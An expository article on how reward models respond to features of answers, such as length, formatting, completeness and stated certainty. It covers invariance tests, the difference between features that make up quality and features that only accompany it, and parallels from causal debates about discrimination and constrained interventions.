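# Reward-model features that cannot be varied without changing response quality

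## Reward models and the test of changing one feature at a time

A reward model rates an answer to a prompt with a single score. Developers train it to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to improve a language model, because a program can score far more answers than human raters could read. The score is a proxy for response quality, which is how good an answer is by the standard the developers care about. The score can differ from quality because raters sometimes choose an answer that looks thorough over one that is right. Training can also tie the score to features, such as length or bold type, that were merely common among the answers raters chose.

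Designers need to know which features of an answer affect a reward model's score. They usually test a feature by changing it while holding quality fixed, and require that the score not change. This works well for a stray name or a line of formatting, but is difficult when changing the feature also changes the quality. For example, a more complete answer is usually longer, and a confident tone is part of what an answer claims.

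### How people's choices become a score

Reward modelling is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to human comparisons of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

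The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers that, as of its last update, the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chooses the second answer.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ for the answer the rater passed over, and $r(x, y)$ for the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability of preference:

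$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all the pairs. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually start with an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number.

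Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 1.6 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts have no common scale.

The formula also does not include the rater's reason for the choice. In the South African pair, the chosen answer was correct, was much longer, and warned that it might be unreliable. Raising the score for any one of these features would make the rater's choice more probable under the formula. Finding out which of them mattered requires other pairs, in which an answer has some of these features but not the others. Few such pairs exist for a feature that nearly always accompanies quality.

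Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the policy (the language model that produces the answers) to increase expected reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In best-of-n selection, described in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), they leave the policy unchanged, sample n answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. They keep that answer whether it leads by 0.01 or by 3, so a small error in the score can determine what a user sees.

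### Sensitivity, endorsed and not

Sensitivity is how much the reward changes when a feature of the answer changes. Comparing the average score of answers that have the feature with the average score of answers that lack it would not measure this. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which the negative answers also contain more typing errors and sloppier formatting. A plain comparison of positive with negative answers would then register the typing errors too, and could show a large effect of sentiment on a reward model that ignores sentiment entirely. They define the quantity of interest as a causal effect instead:

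$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $X$ is a prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature, identical in every other respect. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts and answers.

Designers want a reward model to be sensitive to some changes, since one that responded to nothing would be useless. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) replaced the final result in a correct mathematics solution with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. The reward should fall in response to this change. This is an endorsed sensitivity, meaning one that the designers would accept if they fully understood it.

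Other rewarded features are clearly undesirable. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for features that raise the reward on average even though a judge favours the version without them. The judge was a strong language model standing in for people. One such feature was triple spacing between words. In answers to questions about political opinions, it raised the score from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, by 0.41 on average in one batch of the search, but the judge favoured the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

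The words "if they understood it fully" matter to the definition. A designer who learns only that longer answers earn more reward cannot say whether that is acceptable without also knowing what the extra words contain.

### The invariance test

An isolating edit changes one feature of an answer and nothing else that affects its quality. A reward model passes an invariance test if its reward stays the same after such an edit. Adding triple spaces is close to a perfect isolating edit because it leaves every word in place and adds nothing a reader could want.

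The formal version of the requirement is older than its use on reward models. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, considered programs that predict a label from a text, such as whether a review is favourable. Change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and the prediction should not move. Let $Z$ be the information that should have no influence, here the cuisine, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have read had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

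$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

apart from cases whose total probability is zero. For a reward model, the predictor is the score with the prompt held constant, and the condition becomes $r(x, y(z)) = r(x, y(z'))$, where $y(z)$ and $y(z')$ are the two versions of the answer.

The definition takes $Z$ as given, so someone has to decide beforehand that cuisine is irrelevant. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that whether a dependence counts as spurious is a judgement each analyst makes for a particular use. Correlations in the data are not enough to decide it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines reviewers who like pizza, so that in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review as favourable as before, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" removes the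 praise. Since the two words can be equally correlated with praise, a tester needs some knowledge of English and of restaurants to see which one can be swapped.

### A case where the test works

Cooking instructions should be the same whether the person asking mentions being black or being white. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated race or gender, and used a language model to sort them under written rules. The model labelled 1,737 pairs, including the cooking request, as invariant, meaning that the difference should not change the response. It labelled another 379 as pairs where the difference does matter, such as requests for notable female and notable male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, it was reasonable to respond to both prompts in the same way or differently.

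For the invariant pairs, they then took answers with no racial or gendered words and scored each one under both prompts, using an open reward model from the Skywork family. Because the answer was identical, any change in the score had to come from the prompt. On average, the score was 0.243 higher when the prompt named a white person than when it named a black person, and 0.236 higher when it named a man than when it named a woman.

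Part of that gap is harmless. Scores for different prompts have no common scale, so adding a fixed bonus to every answer to one prompt doesn't change how those answers rank. But the gap varied between answers. Answers that the language model had written for the white user gained 0.331 when scored under the white user's prompt, while answers it had written for the black user gained only 0.153. The reward model was scoring answers higher when they were fitted to the race in the prompt, so training against it would push the policy to treat the two users differently. The test gives a clear result here because nobody doubts that the same recipe is equally good for both users.

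Testers can find similar cases within the answers. In the mathematics portion of RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for grading reward models, the correct solution always puts its result in a typeset box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The share of pairs that a reward model ranked correctly could fall from above 95% to 73%. Even with edits this small, it is hard to be sure that quality stays equal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrapping an answer in quotation marks might justifiably lower its score for style, so they mostly apply a change to both answers in a pair and check that the ranking stays the same.

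### Three answers about a drug

The features are harder to separate in the next example. A user asks for a drug's side effects, and a reward model scores three possible answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Side effects named | Words | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 54 | 1.0 |
| B | the same 3 | 90 | 1.3 |
| C | 5 | 90 | 1.6 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model predicts that raters would choose B over A 57% of the time, C over B 57% of the time, and C over A 65% of the time. Best-of-n selection would always return C from these three responses, or B if the policy had produced only A and B.

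Whether the designers should accept each of these differences depends on what the model is rewarding. B and C have the same length but differ in how much information they give the patient, so the 0.3 between them looks like a reward for completeness. A and B name the same effects, so the 0.3 between them looks like a reward for 36 extra words. The designers will probably object if those words are padding, meaning that they add length but no information the reader can use. They may not object if the words explain a medical term.

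C's lead of 0.6 over A is harder to interpret. B's lead of 0.3 for the same number of added words doesn't establish that half of C's lead comes from length, because C's added words name and describe two more side effects. The table doesn't show that the reward model scores those words at the same rate as B's, or that C's score includes a separate amount for length at all. A designer who wants patients to hear about all five effects probably wouldn't want to subtract 0.3 from the answer that lists them.

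### Completeness with length, correctness with tone

Completeness and length are hard to vary separately, because telling the reader more usually takes more words, and an edit meant to add only words easily adds information as well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models favour verbose answers, and illustrates the edit with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The short version mentions heart health, stronger muscles and less stress. The long version is wordier, but it also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which a reader might well find useful, and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone.

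The other hard case is separating confident tone from correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that open with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with answers that open with "The answer is". The edit is hardly bigger than swapping a name, but it changes what the answer asserts and how much a reader will rely on it. The hedge is therefore helpful if the answer is wrong and unhelpful if it is right. The connection is even closer in statements about side effects. "This drug causes dizziness" sounds more confident than "this drug causes dizziness in some patients", but it is less accurate if the drug affects only some patients. A tester has little room to vary the tone while keeping the accuracy the same. Some features may even be part of quality by definition, in which case a more skilful rewrite would not help.

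Researchers who audit automatic graders have handled these cases differently. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on shortcuts, counts verbosity and tone among the surface properties that a rewrite can neutralize while preserving the content that matters. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing language models that grade answers. In its worked example, by contrast, the tool's planning agent left verbosity out of the invariance tests because the grading instructions gave credit for depth, so a longer answer might deserve its higher score. Wang and colleagues steered their search away from any feature that could not be added or removed without major changes to the answer.

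Leaving such features out is a sensible way to avoid confounds, but it means that an audit provides the least information about the features that are hardest to edit. *DynaCF* has a similar problem in its scoring. It gives each training pair a sensitivity score, which is higher for less stable preferences, and it gives zero to any pair that has no valid rewrite.

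## Features that make up quality and features that only accompany it

A tester who fails to write an edit that changes a feature without changing the answer's quality can't always tell why. The edit may just be hard to write, or it may be impossible because the feature is part of what makes the answer good.

A feature is constitutive of quality if it is part of what makes a response good, so varying it changes the quality. For example, a good answer to a question about a drug's side effects consists in naming the real ones. Other features are only correlated with quality, meaning that they accompany it in the data but could be varied without changing it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how length could become one such feature. Raters may unconsciously associate longer answers with more comprehensive ones, and a reward model trained on their choices then favours length.

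### A test with an ideal judge

We can tell the two kinds of feature apart by imagining a judge who knows everything about an answer, including whether each claim is true, what the user needs and how the user will read it. If this judge could find the feature changed and the quality the same, the feature is only correlated with quality. Otherwise, it is constitutive of quality.

The judge has to hold fixed everything else that matters to quality. Otherwise an improvement elsewhere could hide a loss. An answer that drops one side effect but explains the other four more clearly might be just as good overall, and the test would wrongly class completeness as a mere correlate. Write $F(y)$ for the feature, $O(y)$ for everything else about the answer that bears on quality, and $Q(x, y)$ for quality. The link is correlated at prompt $x$ if there is a pair of possible answers $y$ and $y'$ with

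$$F(y) \neq F(y'), \qquad O(y) = O(y'), \qquad Q(x, y) = Q(x, y')$$

and constitutive if there is no such pair. The pair only has to be possible. Nobody needs to have written it, and ordinary raters need not be able to recognise it.

The result depends on the designers' standard, because quality here means whatever they care about in an answer. If they count courtesy as part of a good answer, the judge will mark down a curt one. The result also depends on how the tester describes the feature. "Names every side effect ever reported" is not constitutive, since a patient may have no use for an effect seen once in a million people. "Names every side effect this patient has reason to know about" better describes what the user asked for.

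Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, build a similar division into a training method. They separate an answer's causal attributes $C$, such as factuality and relevance, from its spurious attributes $SP$, such as length and formatting. Their central assumption is

$$R^* \perp SP \mid x, C$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. Once the prompt and the causal attributes are known, the spurious ones carry no further information about how good the answer is. A language model lists the causal attributes for each question, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse.

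Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious attribute can change along with a causal one, for example when a clearer answer is also longer. They therefore also pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally. Neither answer is useful there, so the model learns not to prefer the longer one. This avoids the need for an edit that changes clarity without changing length, but it directly teaches the model to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant. It doesn't determine how much of the clearer answer's higher score on the original question should come from its extra words.

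### Six features of an answer

The table applies the test to the question about side effects. Each row describes two answers that differ in one feature.

| Feature | What the judge compares | Link |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | The same three effects in a sentence or as bullets | Correlated |
| Number of citations | A claim with one citation, or with two to the same leaflet | Correlated |
| Politeness | The same answer with or without "Great question!" | Correlated |
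| Length | The same content in slightly more or fewer words | Correlated |
| Covering all the points asked for | Three of the five effects, or all five | Constitutive |
| Stated certainty | "Causes dizziness", or "causes dizziness in some patients" | Constitutive |

Being easy to follow is part of a response's quality. List formatting is one way to achieve that, and the two are easy to confuse. Ten steps for changing a tyre are easier to follow as a numbered list than as one dense paragraph, so the judge would prefer the list. The list helps the user find the next step, but short paragraphs with clear openings could make that just as easy.

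If the designers want readers to be able to check claims, removing an answer's only citation for a drug dose, such as the drug's leaflet, makes the answer worse even if the dose is right. A second citation to the same leaflet adds nothing. A reward model that counted citations regardless of what they support would be rewarding a correlate of quality, and would presumably reward invented citations too.

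Padding takes time to read, so a strict judge might rank answer B, which takes 90 words to name the same three effects as A, slightly below A. Length is still only a correlate of quality, because some rewordings change the word count without making the answer less useful. For example, "nausea is common" and "many patients feel sick" are about equally useful.

The two sentences about dizziness can't be equally accurate, so the judge can't rate them the same. An answer is better when the certainty it expresses matches the evidence for its claims, so adding certainty sometimes improves an answer and sometimes makes it worse. Some hedges don't affect this match. If a writer puts "I think" in front of everything, deleting it may not change the claim.

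### Links that run one way, or hold for some prompts only

A more complete answer is usually longer, since naming five side effects takes more words than naming three. But an answer can also be made longer without naming more side effects.

A tester may therefore be able to vary length alone from one starting answer but not from another. Padding A from 54 words to 90 or cutting B back from 90 to 54 leaves coverage unchanged. But C names five effects in 90 words, and if it has no words to spare, an editor can shorten it only by removing a side effect or an explanation. An audit that only shortened concise answers would suggest that length and completeness are inseparable, but padding the same answers would easily separate them.

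Whether a feature is part of quality also depends on the prompt. Length is part of quality when the user asks for an answer in under 50 words, and so are bullets when the user asks for them. Politeness is essential in a letter of condolence but optional in an answer about side effects.

The correlation between a feature and preference also varies with the type of prompt. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, lists surface patterns that predict which of two answers is preferred. On prompts about facts, the odds of being preferred were 2.83 times as high for answers with section headers. On mathematics prompts, they were 3.75 times as high for answers containing the phrase "step by step". On prompts that set precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was statistically significant after correcting for the number tested, which may partly be due to a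 shortage of examples. The odds don't measure whether the headers helped anyone, but the results suggest that a pattern learned from one kind of prompt may predict preferences poorly on another.

A designer therefore can't assume that length is spurious for every task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* treats length as spurious for mathematical reasoning, where a longer derivation of the same result is often no better. That would be harder to defend when a patient asks about side effects.

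### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Researchers studying text classifiers encountered this problem before reward models became common. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the training examples often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence. A program can therefore do well by answering "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not", and researchers came to call negation a spurious feature.

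Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that negation is very different from a feature such as a director's name in a film review. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves a favourable review favourable. But if one sentence states that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time and the next is "The differential will not grow", the second contradicts the first, and removing "not" would remove the contradiction.

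They describe the difference with two probabilities. Let $w$ be the feature, $\bar{w}$ its absence, $c$ the rest of the text and $\ell$ the label of interest. $L$ is the text's actual label, $L_{w}$ is the label it would have with the feature, and $L_{\bar{w}}$ is the label it would have if something else stood in the feature's place. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed:

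$$PN = P\big(L_{\bar{w}} \neq \ell \mid w,\ c,\ L = \ell\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if someone added the feature:

$$PS = P\big(L_{w} = \ell \mid \bar{w},\ c,\ L \neq \ell\big)$$

Averaging over texts gives the feature a single probability of necessity and a single probability of sufficiency. If a pharmacist accepts 100 answers that name all five of the drug's side effects, but rejects 95 of them after one effect is deleted from each, the probability of necessity is 0.95. If the pharmacist rejects 100 answers that leave out at least one effect, but accepts 40 of them after the missing effects are added, the probability of sufficiency is 0.40. The other 60 are still rejected because they also contain other errors.

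A director's name is irrelevant because its probability of necessity and its probability of sufficiency (PS) are both low. Negation has a high probability of necessity but a low PS, since plenty of sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. Joshi and colleagues measure how spurious a feature is by its insufficiency, $1 - PS$. They acknowledge that a strict reading would make nearly every feature in language spurious, because context can alter the effect of almost anything. Even a film title can be necessary, as in a review that praises a film only by comparing it with *Titanic*.

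A model should not be invariant to a necessary feature. If changing the feature changes the correct label, a model that gives the same output before and after the change must be wrong at least once. A reward model that was invariant to completeness would give A and C the same score, although the patient would learn about two more effects from C. A reward model should not rely on a necessary feature alone either, for example by giving a high reward to any answer that names five effects, even if two of them are made up.

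Changing the feature and requiring a constant output is therefore a suitable test only for irrelevant features. For necessary ones, Joshi and colleagues discuss keeping the feature and changing the label. But the tester has to alter something else to change the label, and the model may fail because of that alteration. Joshi and colleagues tried this with word overlap between two sentences, which programs often treat as a sign that the second follows from the first. When overlap was high but the second sentence did not follow, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on a purpose-built test set and 93.6% of the time on examples from an ordinary dataset. The purpose-built set used constructions that were rare in training, such as the passive voice, so overlap alone can't explain the lower score. A tester who keeps five side effects in an answer and falsifies one would face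 the same ambiguity. A high reward might mean that the reward model bases its score on the number of side effects, or only that it failed to detect the false one.

A feature can have a high probability of necessity without being constitutive, because that probability depends on which replacements the tester tries. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the actor paid the doctor". Changing "the actor" to "the teacher" breaks the inference, while changing it to "an actor" does not. Joshi and colleagues give overlap a high probability of necessity because a random replacement is unlikely to be a synonym. The ideal judge would still call overlap a correlate, since at least one change leaves the label the same. In the earlier example, the negation is constitutive but the word "not" is a correlate, since "never" could replace it.

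Length is a similar case. Deleting 36 words at random from B would probably ruin it, but a good editor could cut 36 words of padding without harming it. An automated estimate based on random deletions would therefore make length look like part of quality.

### Predicting the label and changing it

Balancing the training data until no feature predicts the label on its own may not spare designers these judgements. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that any correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious in language tasks. Eisenstein replied with a toy model of restaurant reviews to show that being uninformative and being invariant are different requirements. A feature is uninformative if knowing it leaves the odds of each label unchanged, whereas invariance concerns whether changing it would change the label.

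The pizza reviews already illustrate one direction: the word "pizza" predicts praise, but the label is invariant to it.

A feature can also affect quality without predicting the label by itself. Suppose that favourable reviews are split evenly between "was great" and "wasn't disappointing", and unfavourable ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't great". The word "great" and the negation each appear equally often in both groups, so neither predicts the label alone. But removing the negation from a review reverses its meaning. A model trained to ignore negation because the data were balanced would get some of these reviews wrong.

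If longer answers won half of the training comparisons, length would be uninformative on average, but the extra content in C would still have value to the patient. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Bu and colleagues tried balancing the data by length and, separately, giving the reward model one output for length and another for everything else. Both methods weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also made the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. Some of those raters may have been swayed by padding, so not every failure is necessarily a mistake about quality. But if length carried some information about completeness, as seems likely, removing its influence in all cases would lose that information too.

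### Whether sex can be changed on its own

Researchers who study discrimination have argued over a very similar test, which checks whether a decision changes when a person's sex is changed and everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the idea behind this test is confused.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. In the usual causal diagram, one arrow runs directly from sex to admission and another path runs through choice of department. Analysts then test for discrimination along the direct arrow by varying sex while holding the department fixed.

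The argument against this analysis runs as follows:

1. Varying sex alone relies on modularity, the assumption that an experimenter can alter one causal link in a model and leave the others as they were.
2. Modularity fails when a supposed effect is part of what its supposed cause is.
3. Sex, as a social status, consists partly of its supposed effects, such as the subjects and careers that people see as suitable for men or for women.
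4. Altering these patterns therefore alters what sex means as a status, so the experimenter has not held it constant while changing something separate.
5. A test that changes only sex therefore doesn't isolate the thing that makes sex discrimination wrong.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann support the second premise with the example of Catholicism. A cause comes before its effect and exists independently of it, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection help make Catholicism the religion it is, so they are not related to it as cause and effect. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if every Catholic attended Saturday services at a temple instead, it would be odd to insist that "Catholic" still meant the same thing and still had all its other effects.

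For the third premise, they compare sex with having attached earlobes. Rejecting an applicant because of her earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it wouldn't be discrimination in the same serious sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people began steering those with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobes would become a category worth protecting. They think the category matters because of the patterns that the causal analysis holds fixed.

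The objection is conceptual, so better experimental technique would not answer it. Kohler-Hausmann had earlier made the same point about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The two authors' later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, does not rule out tests of discrimination, but it calls for testers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what fair treatment requires.

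The third premise is the most open to dispute. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts for the sake of argument that race is socially constructed, but denies that it must therefore consist only of the ways it shows up. When researchers send employers matching résumés under stereotypically black and white names, they change a signal of race without changing race itself. In Weinberger's view, this is a fairly clean test of one kind of discrimination.

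### Letting the dependent features change too

Another reply is to drop the requirement that everything else stay the same. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, imagine a university that grants tenure on the number of publications alone. It turns down Clara and Mike, who have 12 papers each, and promotes Vincent, who has 18. Compared with Mike, Clara has no grounds for complaint. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers has found that parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. If she would have had 18 papers without that disadvantage, Vincent is arguably the better comparison.

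Mike is the ceteris paribus comparator, the person who matches Clara with all else equal. Vincent is the mutatis mutandis comparator, the person who matches her after the appropriate adjustments. Let $d$ measure the distance between two people's unprotected attributes, $x_i$ be Clara's attributes, $x_{i'}$ the comparator's, and $\epsilon$ the largest distance that still counts as similar. The two comparators satisfy

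$$d(x_i, x_{i'}) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad d(\tilde{x}_i, x_{i'}) \le \epsilon$$

respectively, where $\tilde{x}_i$ is an estimate of what Clara's attributes would have been had she belonged to the other group. The idea has a precedent in Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who change a protected attribute, hold fixed only the things that don't causally depend on it, and let the rest follow.

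The choice of comparator can make a large difference. Álvarez and Ruggieri applied both comparators to data on 21,790 law school applicants and a simulated admissions rule that used only grades and test scores. For each non-white applicant, they compared rejection rates among 50 similar non-white applicants and 50 white applicants who resembled the comparator. They found 61 possible cases of racial discrimination with the all-else-equal comparator, and 337 with the one whose grades and scores were adjusted for the estimated effect of race. For sex, the count rose only from 229 to 253. Deciding who counts as similar is already a judgement about fairness, so these figures can't establish which comparator is right, and Álvarez and Ruggieri don't claim that either is.

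Their reply only partly answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. It stops holding publications fixed, but it still treats gender as a separate cause of publications, which is the kind of model Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) address the objection more directly in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They treat race as a higher-level description of more detailed facts, in the way that red is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. Nobody can turn a red object blue while keeping it crimson, but an experimenter can still test whether a bird pecks at red objects by changing the shade, which changes the colour too.

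Someone still has to decide which details should change. Mossé and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a man and a woman apply for the same job, both wearing make-up and skirts. One could defend this design as holding everything but gender fixed, or object that clothing norms are part of gender, so the clothes should have differed. They regard the choice of design as partly a normative question, which no account of causation can settle alone.

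### How far the parallel with reward models goes

The argument applies well to completeness. Naming the effects is what makes the drug answer complete, so a tester can't make it more complete without changing which effects it names. The natural alternative is a mutatis mutandis comparison, in which the tester compares A with C and lets the word count rise as it normally would, instead of forcing five effects into 54 words.

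However, a reward model that only counted words would also score C above A. Comparing A with C measures the joint effect of length and completeness, because both change. To find out whether the reward model rewards words that add nothing, designers also need to compare A with B. They can do this because length is only a correlate of completeness. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not justify exempting a feature from an invariance test merely because it usually accompanies quality.

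Admissions and reward models also differ in what follows when one feature is part of another. An admissions decision should not depend on sex, so if choice of department is part of what sex is, decisions based on department may be discriminatory too. A reward is supposed to depend on quality, so if a feature is part of quality, the reward should respond to it and its influence is not suspect.

Designers of reward models largely set the standard for a good answer, whereas nobody has that kind of control over a social status such as sex, whose meaning depends on the habits of millions of people. If the designers decide that courtesy doesn't count, politeness only correlates with quality. They have less control over stated certainty, because readers learn what a hedge means from how often they meet it. If a policy opened every answer with "I'm not entirely sure", readers would soon be unable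 to use the phrase to tell which answers to doubt, and a single answer with that opening would be less useful than before, although its wording hadn't changed.

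## What a rewriting experiment measures when features move together

A rewriter told to make an answer more complete can't name more of a drug's side effects without either lengthening the answer or spending fewer words on each effect, and the instruction doesn't specify which. Similarly, total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol in the blood. A doctor can't raise the total without raising at least one kind, and the goal of raising the total doesn't determine which one.

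### Settings that cannot occur together

In a standard causal model, each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes. To represent an intervention, an analyst replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, and may do this for any set of variables at once. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) point out in *Causal Models with Constraints* that this allows contradictions. For example, an analyst could set low-density cholesterol (LDL) to 120 milligrams per decilitre, high-density cholesterol (HDL) to 70 and their total to 180, although 120 and 70 add up to 190.

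They solve this by adding a constraint set, which lists the combinations of values that can occur. For a combination outside the set, every prediction is vacuously true, because no possible case could contradict it. The model then implies both that heart disease would rise and that it would fall.

Even when an intervention is possible, the analyst has to choose which variables can change. Suppose that diet determines the level of each kind of cholesterol and the analyst sets the total to a higher value. The equations keep every kind at its old level, so the parts no longer add up to the total and the model has no solution. The analyst has to disconnect at least one part, which means deleting its equation and letting the constraint determine its value. If the analyst disconnects only LDL, it rises by the whole increase and the other kinds stay the same. If the analyst disconnects every kind,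 any combination with the right sum is a solution.

The effect of changing a total can depend heavily on which of its parts changes. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous when it fixes a total but not the parts that have the causal effects. In their invented example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. A patient can have a medium total with high LDL and low HDL, which gives an 80% chance of heart disease, or with low LDL and high HDL, which gives a 10% chance. The rate in the whole population works out to about 48%, so bringing a patient's total to medium could raise or lower the risk. A randomized trial of one drug would give a single figure, which would not reveal that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on risk.

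Researchers have made this mistake when studying diet and heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that some diet experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced it, because the diets had raised different kinds of cholesterol.

Spirtes and Scheines recommend reporting the whole range of possible effects, or saying that the effect can't be determined. They note that the ambiguity would be harmless if both ways of reaching a medium total gave a 30% chance of heart disease, because the analyst could then predict the result without knowing which one the patient had followed.

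### Three ways to name five side effects

In each drug answer, the total number of words equals the number of side effects named multiplied by the average number of words per effect. Answer A names three effects in 54 words and Answer C names five in 90, so both average 18 words per effect. The table shows what can happen when a rewriter starts from Answer A and has to name all five effects.

| What the rewriter does | Effects | Words per effect | Total words |
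|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answer A) | 3 | 18 | 54 |
| Lets the total rise (answer C) | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Keeps the total fixed | 5 | 10.8 | 54 |
| Keeps both fixed | 5 | 18 | 54 (impossible) |

An isolating edit would have to produce the last row. In Beckers and colleagues' terms, the rewriter has to disconnect either the total or the words per effect. An instruction to name all the side effects doesn't specify which, so it is as ambiguous as an instruction to change a patient's total cholesterol.

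Keeping the total word count fixed removes length from the comparison, but adding effects then leaves fewer words to explain each one. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give the example of a person whose hours of work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. Nobody can lengthen the working day without shortening something else, so nobody can measure the effect of extra work on health separately from the effect of lost sleep, exercise or other time. They add that it is unclear which activity such a change acts on, since a person who exercises more and works less may have meant to do either. Similarly, if a reward model gives a low score to an answer that covers five effects in 54 words, it may be undervaluing completeness or responding to the thinner explanations.

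Testers therefore need to decide in advance which rewrites count as making an answer more complete. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine a scientist who predicts the result of changing one variable. Whenever an experiment comes out differently, the scientist objects that the experimenter must have changed something else too. Under that rule, any causal model that fits the original data passes every experiment. A tester who believed that a reward model ignored length could make the same mistake by discarding each padded answer that scored higher and arguing that the padding must have contained information.

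### Rewriting an answer and then rewriting it back

Language models make it easy to rewrite answers, but they also change things they weren't asked to change. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, corrects for this by rewriting each answer twice.

RATE estimates the average effect of changing one feature and nothing else, and this average depends on which answers the tester starts from. Write $F = 1$ for answers that have the feature and $F = 0$ for answers that lack it. The effect on the treated (ATT) is the average for answers that already have the feature, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average for answers that don't:

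$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid F = 1\big]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid F = 0\big]$$

Removing a feature and adding it can change the reward by different amounts. For example, removing mentions of two side effects from a full answer might lower its reward more than adding two to a poor answer would raise it.

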